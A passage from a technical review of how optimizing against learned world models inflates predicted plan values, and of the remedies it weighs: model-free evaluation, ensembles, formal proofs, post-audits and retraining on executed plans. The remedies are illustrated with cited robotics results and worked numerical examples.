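If the assignment probabilities are right, these corrections cancel the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A better model only makes the result more precise. A variant of the combined method replaces the overall probability of assignment to each location with the share actually assigned there among the refugees whom the rule would send there.

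The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The employment rate without matching was about 34% in both datasets.

| Method | Original data and models from 2018 | Newer data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Combined method | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
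| Combined method, observed share of matches | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

Bansak and colleagues repeated this with other ways of placing refugees and of calculating the chances. All 30 of the model-free and combined estimates were positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and 23 of the intervals lay entirely above zero. The estimates share many of the same refugees, but they are still good evidence that matching helps in this case. They are weaker evidence that the original forecast was unbiased, because the intervals are wide enough that it could have been several points too high.

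Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization made their models underestimate the differences between locations that matching relies on. In the two-city example, regularization instead created a difference that did not exist. The direction of the bias depends on which effects the penalty shrinks, and it can't be determined from the model's predictions alone. For the newer data, Bansak and colleagues used Bayesian models, which already account for selection if the prior is reasonable.

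### A second world model as a check on a planner

The same reasoning applies to a planner. A designer could train one world model on half of the recordings, use it to pick a plan, and forecast that plan's value with a second model trained on the other half. Suppose that all plans are equally good, that both models have normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, and that their errors on the same plan have correlation r. On average, the second model then overestimates the chosen plan's value by r times as much as the first. If the first overestimates it by 10 points and r is 0.8, the second overestimates it by 8.

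Lu and colleagues measured this correlation for checkpoints, the saved results of training runs, that started from the same released model, used the same data and differed only in their random seed. They removed errors that could not affect the choice and compared the rest on the best tenth of the candidate plans. The correlation for pairs of checkpoints ranged from 0.72 to 1.00, so by the rule above, a second checkpoint would remove at most 28% of the overestimate. Training on separate data would probably lower the correlation, but both models would still have the same design and lack the same kinds of experience.

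Splitting can work when the model can represent the environment exactly, as in the ten-state environments where Jiang and colleagues used it to choose planning horizons. Models of camera images or of objects in contact are much further from exact.

The kind of model-free evaluation that settled much of the refugee dispute is rarely possible for plans, because few recordings match a whole plan. If each recorded action had a 10% chance of matching the plan's action, a five-step plan would match one recording in 100,000. The practical alternative is to carry out the plan in a trusted simulator or in the world.

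A second estimate also loses its independence if the planner keeps searching until it finds a plan that the estimate favours. Suppose every plan is worth −1, and a robot carries out a plan only if a second, unbiased estimate of its value is above zero. If the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each plan has a 16% chance of passing. If the robot tries another plan after each rejection, the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is 82%, provided the errors are independent. The second estimate is then part of the selection, so forecasting the value of the plan that passes requires a third estimate.

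### Ensembles trained on the same data

Designers more often train an ensemble and treat disagreement among its members as a warning. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the members do not share. In Bakshi and Bose's study, for example, disagreement understated the errors by a factor of 2.8, which is what one would expect if all members shared 87% of the error variance.

People who check a model can also share its errors. Bakshi and Bose prove that if a person makes independent mistakes when ranking pairs of plans, their rule for limiting search becomes stricter than necessary. If the person makes the same mistakes as the scorer, the rule can rely too heavily on the scorer. This happened when the same person trained and checked the drawer scorer.

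An ensemble can also help choose the plan. Lu and colleagues combine three checkpoints inside the usual CEM search. In each round, every checkpoint scores all 300 sequences. The planner rescales each checkpoint's scores to the same mean and spread, so that none dominates, and averages them. It also penalizes sequences on which the checkpoints disagree. The table shows success on PushT with LeWM.

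| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Released model | 88.0% |
| One further-trained checkpoint | 89.6% |
| One further-trained checkpoint, 900 sequences per round | 89.3% |
| Average of the three checkpoints' parameters | 89.6% |
| Consensus of the three checkpoints | 92.0% |

The comparison with the 900-sequence search matters most, because that search uses as many model evaluations as the consensus does. The consensus led by 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 5.3, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Lu and colleagues had preregistered nine comparisons on several tasks, and the consensus was better in six, but only by half a point on average.

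The correlation between checkpoints explains why the gains are small. If each model's error has a standard deviation of σ, the error of an average of M models has a standard deviation of

σ√(r + (1 − r)/M).

For PushT, r was 0.80, so averaging three checkpoints reduces the error only to 0.93σ, and adding more checkpoints could not bring it below 0.89σ. Using checkpoints from three different training methods lowered r to 0.71, which reduces the error of a three-checkpoint average to 0.90σ. Lu and colleagues found that mixing methods improved the choice among fixed candidates in all six combinations of model and task, although no single improvement was statistically reliable on its own.

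The consensus also cannot correct a score that rewards the wrong outcome, and it needs three times as much computation. On one task, planning took 74 seconds instead of 24.

### Proving that a plan is safe

A formal proof might seem more reliable than a second estimate. Frameworks for guaranteed safe AI combine a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, with a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

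Such a proof holds only relative to the model. In the earlier example of the hidden obstacle, the planner selects a path because the model predicts that it is clear, and a verifier that uses the same model will prove that it is clear. The proof rules out mistakes in the search and covers every outcome the model allows, but it adds no information about the obstacle. A planner that searches for plans the verifier accepts will also find plans that pass only because the model is wrong.

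A proof about the model becomes a guarantee about the world only with a limit on the model's error. If δ is the one-step error from the simulation lemma, taken over every situation the plan can lead to, then over T steps the real probability of a collision can exceed the proven one by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^T.

Suppose the verifier proves a collision risk of at most 1% for a plan of 50 steps. If δ is 0.1%, the real risk may be as high as 5.9%. To guarantee a risk below 2%, the designer would need a δ of about 0.02%.

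The model can also describe a range of possibilities rather than a single prediction. For example, if it allows any friction between two limits, a proof that covers the whole range holds as long as the real friction lies within it. A wider range is more likely to contain the real friction, but the verifier can prove fewer plans safe. Whether the model gives a single prediction or a range, the evidence that it is right must come from outside the proof.

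Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested how far a formally correct model can differ from the intended one. Five language models each translated descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models, with three attempts per game. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical check for requirements such as probabilities summing to 1 and every action leading to a defined state. Only 28 of the 134 had the same structure as the reference model. The most common fault was structure absent from the reference.

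Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two models can describe the same game in different detail. But a verifier could prove theorems about any of the 134, and the mechanical check doesn't show which ones describe the right game. Most real situations have no reference model to compare with.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* starts from the view that the gap between simulation and reality can never close completely.

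A 2026 roadmap calls for strict limits on uncertainty that stop a robot whenever the model's predictions extrapolate into unsafe states. These limits do not help when the model is confident but wrong.

For both proofs and tests, Wang and colleagues require the model to be faithful enough for the particular decisions based on it. They also say a safety claim should name the domain, threats, planning horizon and model version for which it has been established. If a designer retrains the model or lets the planner look further ahead, the old proof no longer covers the plans the robot will carry out.

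## Learning from outcomes: post-audits and retraining on executed plans

A firm that has completed many projects can run a post-audit, which compares the value it predicted for each project it funded with the value the project delivered. If the results fall short by $2 million on average, the firm subtracts $2 million from its next forecast.

This requires no prior and no theory of the errors. The average shortfall includes the effect of selection, any wishful thinking and any mistake that the analysts keep making, so the firm can correct for all of them without telling them apart. But individual shortfalls vary, partly because of luck, so the firm needs many results to estimate the average precisely. If the shortfalls have a standard deviation of $5 million, 25 independent projects determine the average only to within about $1 million.

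Subtracting the same amount from every forecast does not change the ranking of projects. A firm with enough results can go further and fit a line that predicts results from forecasts. If projects forecast at $10 million above average tend to deliver $5 million above average, the slope is one half. This slope is the weight used in shrinkage, which would otherwise have to come from a prior. Selection does not distort the line if the firm chose by forecast alone and the projects are independent, because funded projects are then no different from rejected ones with the same forecast. The slope will still be imprecise, since funded projects all have high forecasts.

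### What a post-audit assumes

To learn from post-audits, a firm must make many comparable decisions, and its forecast errors must be roughly independent. If the shortfalls of any two projects have a correlation of 0.3, then 25 projects provide only about as much information about the average shortfall as three independent ones would. A company whose projects all relied on one oil-price forecast will mostly learn how wrong that forecast was.

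The firm must also keep choosing in the same way. Suppose it audits a period in which it picked from three equally good proposals at a time, and then starts picking from 30. If the errors are independent, its expected disappointment rises from 0.85 to 2.04 standard deviations, so the old correction covers less than half of the new disappointment. Finally, the firm must survive the failures from which it learns. An oil company that would go bankrupt after its first dry well cannot drill 25 wells and study the dry ones.

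### What one audit tells a planner

A robot can easily collect enough results because it observes the outcome of an action within seconds and can compare predicted and actual states at every step instead of waiting for one final figure.

A world model's errors are correlated across plans, which can be an advantage when learning from outcomes. In the earlier case, 30 equally good plans had errors with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of σ. Before any audit, the shared error could easily be 0.95σ in either direction. The robot carries out the best-scored plan and measures the shortfall, which is the shared error plus that plan's own error. The plan's own error averages 0.65σ and varies by only about 0.16σ, so subtracting 0.65σ from the shortfall gives the shared error to within about 0.16σ, if luck plays no part in the outcome. A firm that commissions a new study for every decision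 learns much less from a single result, because the next study will have a different shared error.

Knowing the shared error helps a robot decide whether to act at all, but not which plan to choose.

One audit also reveals little about plan-specific errors elsewhere. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans in 100 groups, trying one plan reveals the error of the 100 plans in its group but leaves the estimates of the other 9,900 as uncertain as before.

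### Two rounds of audit

The hardest condition for a planner to meet is a stable way of choosing. Suppose a model predicts the value of four ways for a robot to move a box. After each trial, the designer corrects the prediction for the method the robot used.

| Way of moving the box | True value | Original prediction | After the first audit | After the second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the left | 8 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
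| Push from the right | 9 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Drag | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Lift | 13 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The robot first pushes from the left and gets 8 instead of the forecast 20, a shortfall of 12. If the designer only subtracted 12 from every forecast, the robot would keep pushing from the left. With the corrected model, it pushes from the right and gets 9 instead of the forecast 17, a shortfall of 8. Subtracting 12 from 17 would have given a forecast of 5, which is too low.

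The planner now chooses to drag the box, with a predicted value of 14. The two shortfalls average 10, so a conventional post-audit would lower this forecast to 4, although dragging is actually worth 12. If leaving the box alone were worth 5, the correction would make the robot reject a good plan. The shortfalls came from errors that the designer has since removed, so they no longer show how far off the forecast for the new plan is.

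Correcting the model raised the value of the chosen plan from 8 to 9 and then to 12. But once the robot has dragged the box and the designer has lowered that prediction to 12, the planner will keep choosing to drag. It never tries lifting, which is worth 13, because the model's prediction for lifting is too low. Although auditing only the chosen plans exposes overestimates, it can leave underestimates in place indefinitely.

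Correcting errors one region at a time is also slow. If the 100 groups of plans are all worth the same and each audit corrects one group, the planner overestimates its first choice by 2.5σ on average, its second by 2.1σ and its tenth by 1.3σ. A search that can reach thousands of regions, each with its own error, needs a model that generalizes from a few trials to many untried plans.

### Retraining on the planner's own data

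A designer can therefore keep the full record of each executed plan and retrain the model on it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this achieves. They start with the usual procedure, in which someone collects exploration data once, fits a model and plans with it. For any alternative policy,

cost(chosen) − cost(alternative) ≤ planning error + ½ × (C of chosen + C of alternative) × K × model error.

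Here the planning error is how far the planner fell short of the best policy in its own model, and K grows with the square of the horizon. The model error is an average over the data. As in the discussion of the simulation lemma, a policy's C is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the policy encounters a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

The alternative's C is unavoidable, since no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that goes where there are no data. The problem is the chosen policy's C. Where data are sparse, the model may badly underestimate costs, which leads the planner to favor policies that go there. Ross and Bagnell show that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data.

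Their remedy adapts an earlier method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In each round, half of the new data come from exploration and half from running the current policy. The designer adds them to all the earlier data, retrains the model and plans again. The average cost of the policies from all rounds then exceeds that of any alternative by at most

average planning error + C of alternative × K × (error of the best available model on all the data + a learning term),

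and the learning term shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue, if the training method is suitable.

The chosen policy's C has disappeared because half of each round's data come from that policy, so the policy can't encounter any situation more than twice as often as it appears in those data. In the earlier table example, the model's average error was only 0.5%, although it was wrong half the time near the edge. If the planner picks a plan that stays near the edge, about half of the next round's data will come from there, and the same model's average error on them will be about 25%. A model can then no longer have a low average error while predicting badly near the edge. If no available model can predict both the edge and the rest of the table, the error stays high, and the designer knows a better type of model is needed.

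The guarantee requires only that one of the candidate models predict well in the situations that the policies and the exploration reach. It doesn't require any of them to be true, which was the main point of dispute about Bayesian corrections.

The half of the data that comes from exploration guards against the problem with lifting the box. Ross and Bagnell compared their method with an earlier one by Abbeel and Ng. The earlier method used an expert's demonstrations in the first round and only the planner's own data after that. As the planner's data accumulate, the demonstrations become a small share of the total, and the model may fit them poorly. In the comparison, the earlier method improved at first and then plateaued.

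Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. It had to hover in strong random disturbances, and one version added a delay that their type of model could not represent. In each version, training on exploration data alone led to good hovering with only one of the three data sources they tried, while their method succeeded with all three. Their method eventually did better than the expert controller that had supplied some of the data.

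The guarantee covers the average policy and the best one in the sequence. It extends to the last policy only if successive policies settle into similar behaviour, which they have not done if the planner keeps moving to new overrated regions. The robot must also carry out every round's policy, including the bad ones.

### Spending labels where the planner goes

The same idea works for a faulty reward. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, hard search against a scorer trained on 500 programmed comparisons of recorded clips reached a return of 504, and the robot opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. Keeping the total at 500, they then trained a scorer on 250 of those comparisons, let the planner search against it, and made the other 250 comparisons on clips from the resulting episodes. With the retrained scorer, hard search reached a return of 834, and the robot opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs.

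Combining this with an uncertainty penalty raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898 and about as good as the result from 2,000 comparisons of recorded clips. The evidence comes from one task and ten runs, but the difference is large, and the number of labels was the same.

Human labels add a difficulty because a person's judgement of an outcome is itself an estimate. As described earlier, Bakshi and Bose's rule for limiting search put too much weight on the drawer scorer when the person who had trained it also ranked the pairs. The return was 574, compared with 845 when another person ranked them.

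They also derive that, if the person's mistakes are small and unrelated to the true returns, agreement overstates the scorer's quality once the covariance between the two sets of mistakes exceeds about half the variance of the person's mistakes. If the scorer's mistakes are three times as large as the person's, a correlation above one sixth between the two sets is enough. The same effect could mislead a firm that asks a project's sponsors to judge whether it succeeded. Physical measurements, such as how far the drawer has moved, avoid this problem.

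### Results with current world models

Retraining has worked best where a model made a recognizable mistake that the robot kept encountering. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* trains a neural network to improve plans, using a fixed world model. In failures on the Cube task, the model predicted successful grasps even when the gripper missed the cube. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the world model LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another, PLDM. Doing nothing already succeeds 56% of the time on this task, so these gains are larger than they look. False grasps became much rarer with LeWM, but the paper doesn't establish when the planner will start exploiting model errors again. The researchers ran two rounds of retraining and kept the one that did better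 on validation tasks, which for LeWM was the first.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, repeated the process seven times on a real humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its handle. They trained policies inside a world model until the policies earned false rewards, for example when the predicted box jumped into the robot's hand or the hand pulled the box from a distance. They then ran these policies on the robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model. The seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to the initial 16.5. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. Retraining removed the false physics in the examples they show, but the success rate also reflects the rest of their method.

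Two related methods retrain repeatedly for the reasons that theory gives. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimism to training data made up mostly of successes, so it adds real attempts, including failures, to that data every round. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) builds on *VLAW* and updates the world model each round because the policy's behaviour has changed.

Other experiments found little or no benefit. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, a simulator ran the plans a gradient planner had found, and the model trained on the true results. The table shows success rates for the gradient planner with differently trained models, and for CEM with the original model.

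| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's own plans | Trained on perturbed data | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Retraining on the planner's plans helped only on PointMaze, a navigation task, and it did not reduce the gap between predicted and real distance to the goal. The more successful method slightly changes recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to still predict the original outcome. This makes the score change more smoothly as the plan changes. The researchers conclude that missing data were not the main cause of the failures. A planner that follows the score's gradient needs that gradient to be accurate, and training on more outcomes does not ensure this. The result is weaker evidence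 about CEM, which doesn't use gradients.

Lu and colleagues tested the value of executed plans more directly. They compared two otherwise identical training methods, one using only ordinary recordings and the other adding candidate plans that they had executed in the simulator. Adding the candidates made no detectable difference to how well the model chose among plans in any of six combinations of model and task. They tested only a single round of training, so the result does not contradict a theory about many rounds. Min and colleagues trained models on the results of different actions from the same starting state, in 72 training runs. Some models got better at predicting how the outcomes differed, but the researchers could not confirm that these models planned better than models given the same amount of ordinary training.

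The kind of failure a model is trained on may matter more than the number of failures. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that a robot model fine-tuned on a benchmark's official data predicted success for 80% of held-out failures. Training on counterfactual failures, which replay a known situation with different actions, reduced this to 38% on average. With equal numbers of failures, the gap between the model's predicted values for successes and failures was 0.124 after training on counterfactual failures and 0.014 after training on new failures from the robot's own policy. A likely reason is that a counterfactual failure shares its starting point with a success, so comparing the two shows the effect of the actions, while an ordinary failure may differ from the recorded successes in many ways at once.

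A robot can also update its model in the middle of a task. *Adapt for Planning, not Just prediction* (2026) tested this in 15 settings that differed from the training data, for example in the mass of an object. Retraining on what the robot had just observed raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. The gain was 13.5 points when the update also favoured models in which the current plan reaches its goal. The robot soon observes whether the plan is working, and the update has to fit those observations too, which should limit any optimizer's curse from this deliberate optimism. Excessive pessimism can be harder to correct, as with lifting the box, because the robot never tries the plan. This argument for optimism holds only where failed attempts do little harm.

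### Outcomes that come too late

Some errors take a long time to show. Suppose a way of gripping objects wears out a joint after 1,000 hours, and 500 robots start using the same model on the same day. They will work for 500,000 hours in total before the first joint fails.

Other outcomes stay hidden from the audit. If a robot has to clear a table and its camera cannot see behind the cupboard, pushing everything behind the cupboard looks like success in both the prediction and the audit. Retraining on that record strengthens the error. Wang and colleagues warn that mistakes in observation and feedback can persist through a model's updates.

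Even an accurate audit may be useless if a failure is irreversible. To show with 95% confidence that a plan causes disaster less than once in 1,000 attempts, a robot would have to carry it out about 3,000 times without a disaster. If the designer then retrains the model and the planner chooses a different plan, those attempts provide little evidence about the new plan.

Staged trials can limit the damage. A robot can first carry out a plan slowly, with little force, or with a cheap copy of a fragile object. If 5% of the planner's choices would break something at full speed and slow trials reveal four fifths of those, about 1% of the plans that pass are still dangerous. That share rises if the planner searches for plans that pass, and slow trials can't reveal dangers that appear only at speed, such as skidding. Designers can also experiment only inside the model. *Towards Bridging the Gap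 between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) runs a humanoid's policy without random variation in its target environment and adds the variation only inside the retrained model. This makes data collection safer, but the less varied recordings correct fewer of the model's errors.

Simulators can supply failures that nobody wants to cause in reality. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) trains robot world models on simulated failures, in which the exact position of every object is known. This lowered the error in predicted object positions by 28%, and the error in predicting how the outcomes of two actions differ by 43%. The second reduction matters most for planning, because a planner chooses between actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. Predictions of real failure videos improved only slightly.

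A simulator can't reveal an error that it shares with the model. If both treat a cardboard box as rigid, no number of simulated trials will show that the gripper crushes it. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a world model used as an evaluator must be sufficiently independent of the system under test and cover the conditions in which that system will work. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) uses a learned model to generate failures, so that a policy can practise avoiding them without damaging hardware. On one dataset, the model produced realistic failures even though it had been fine-tuned there only on successes. Practising on these failures is useful for the policy, but it doesn't audit the model, because the failures are themselves predictions.

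People can find some errors before the robot acts. Besides running the faulty policies, Amigo and colleagues used virtual-reality headsets to control the robot inside its world model and looked for situations where the model predicted the physics wrongly. They then collected real data for those situations. This works if a person can reproduce the robot's actions and recognize the mistake on sight, as when a box flies into a hand. A person watching would not notice if the model predicted that a joint would last 2,000 hours when it would really last 1,000.
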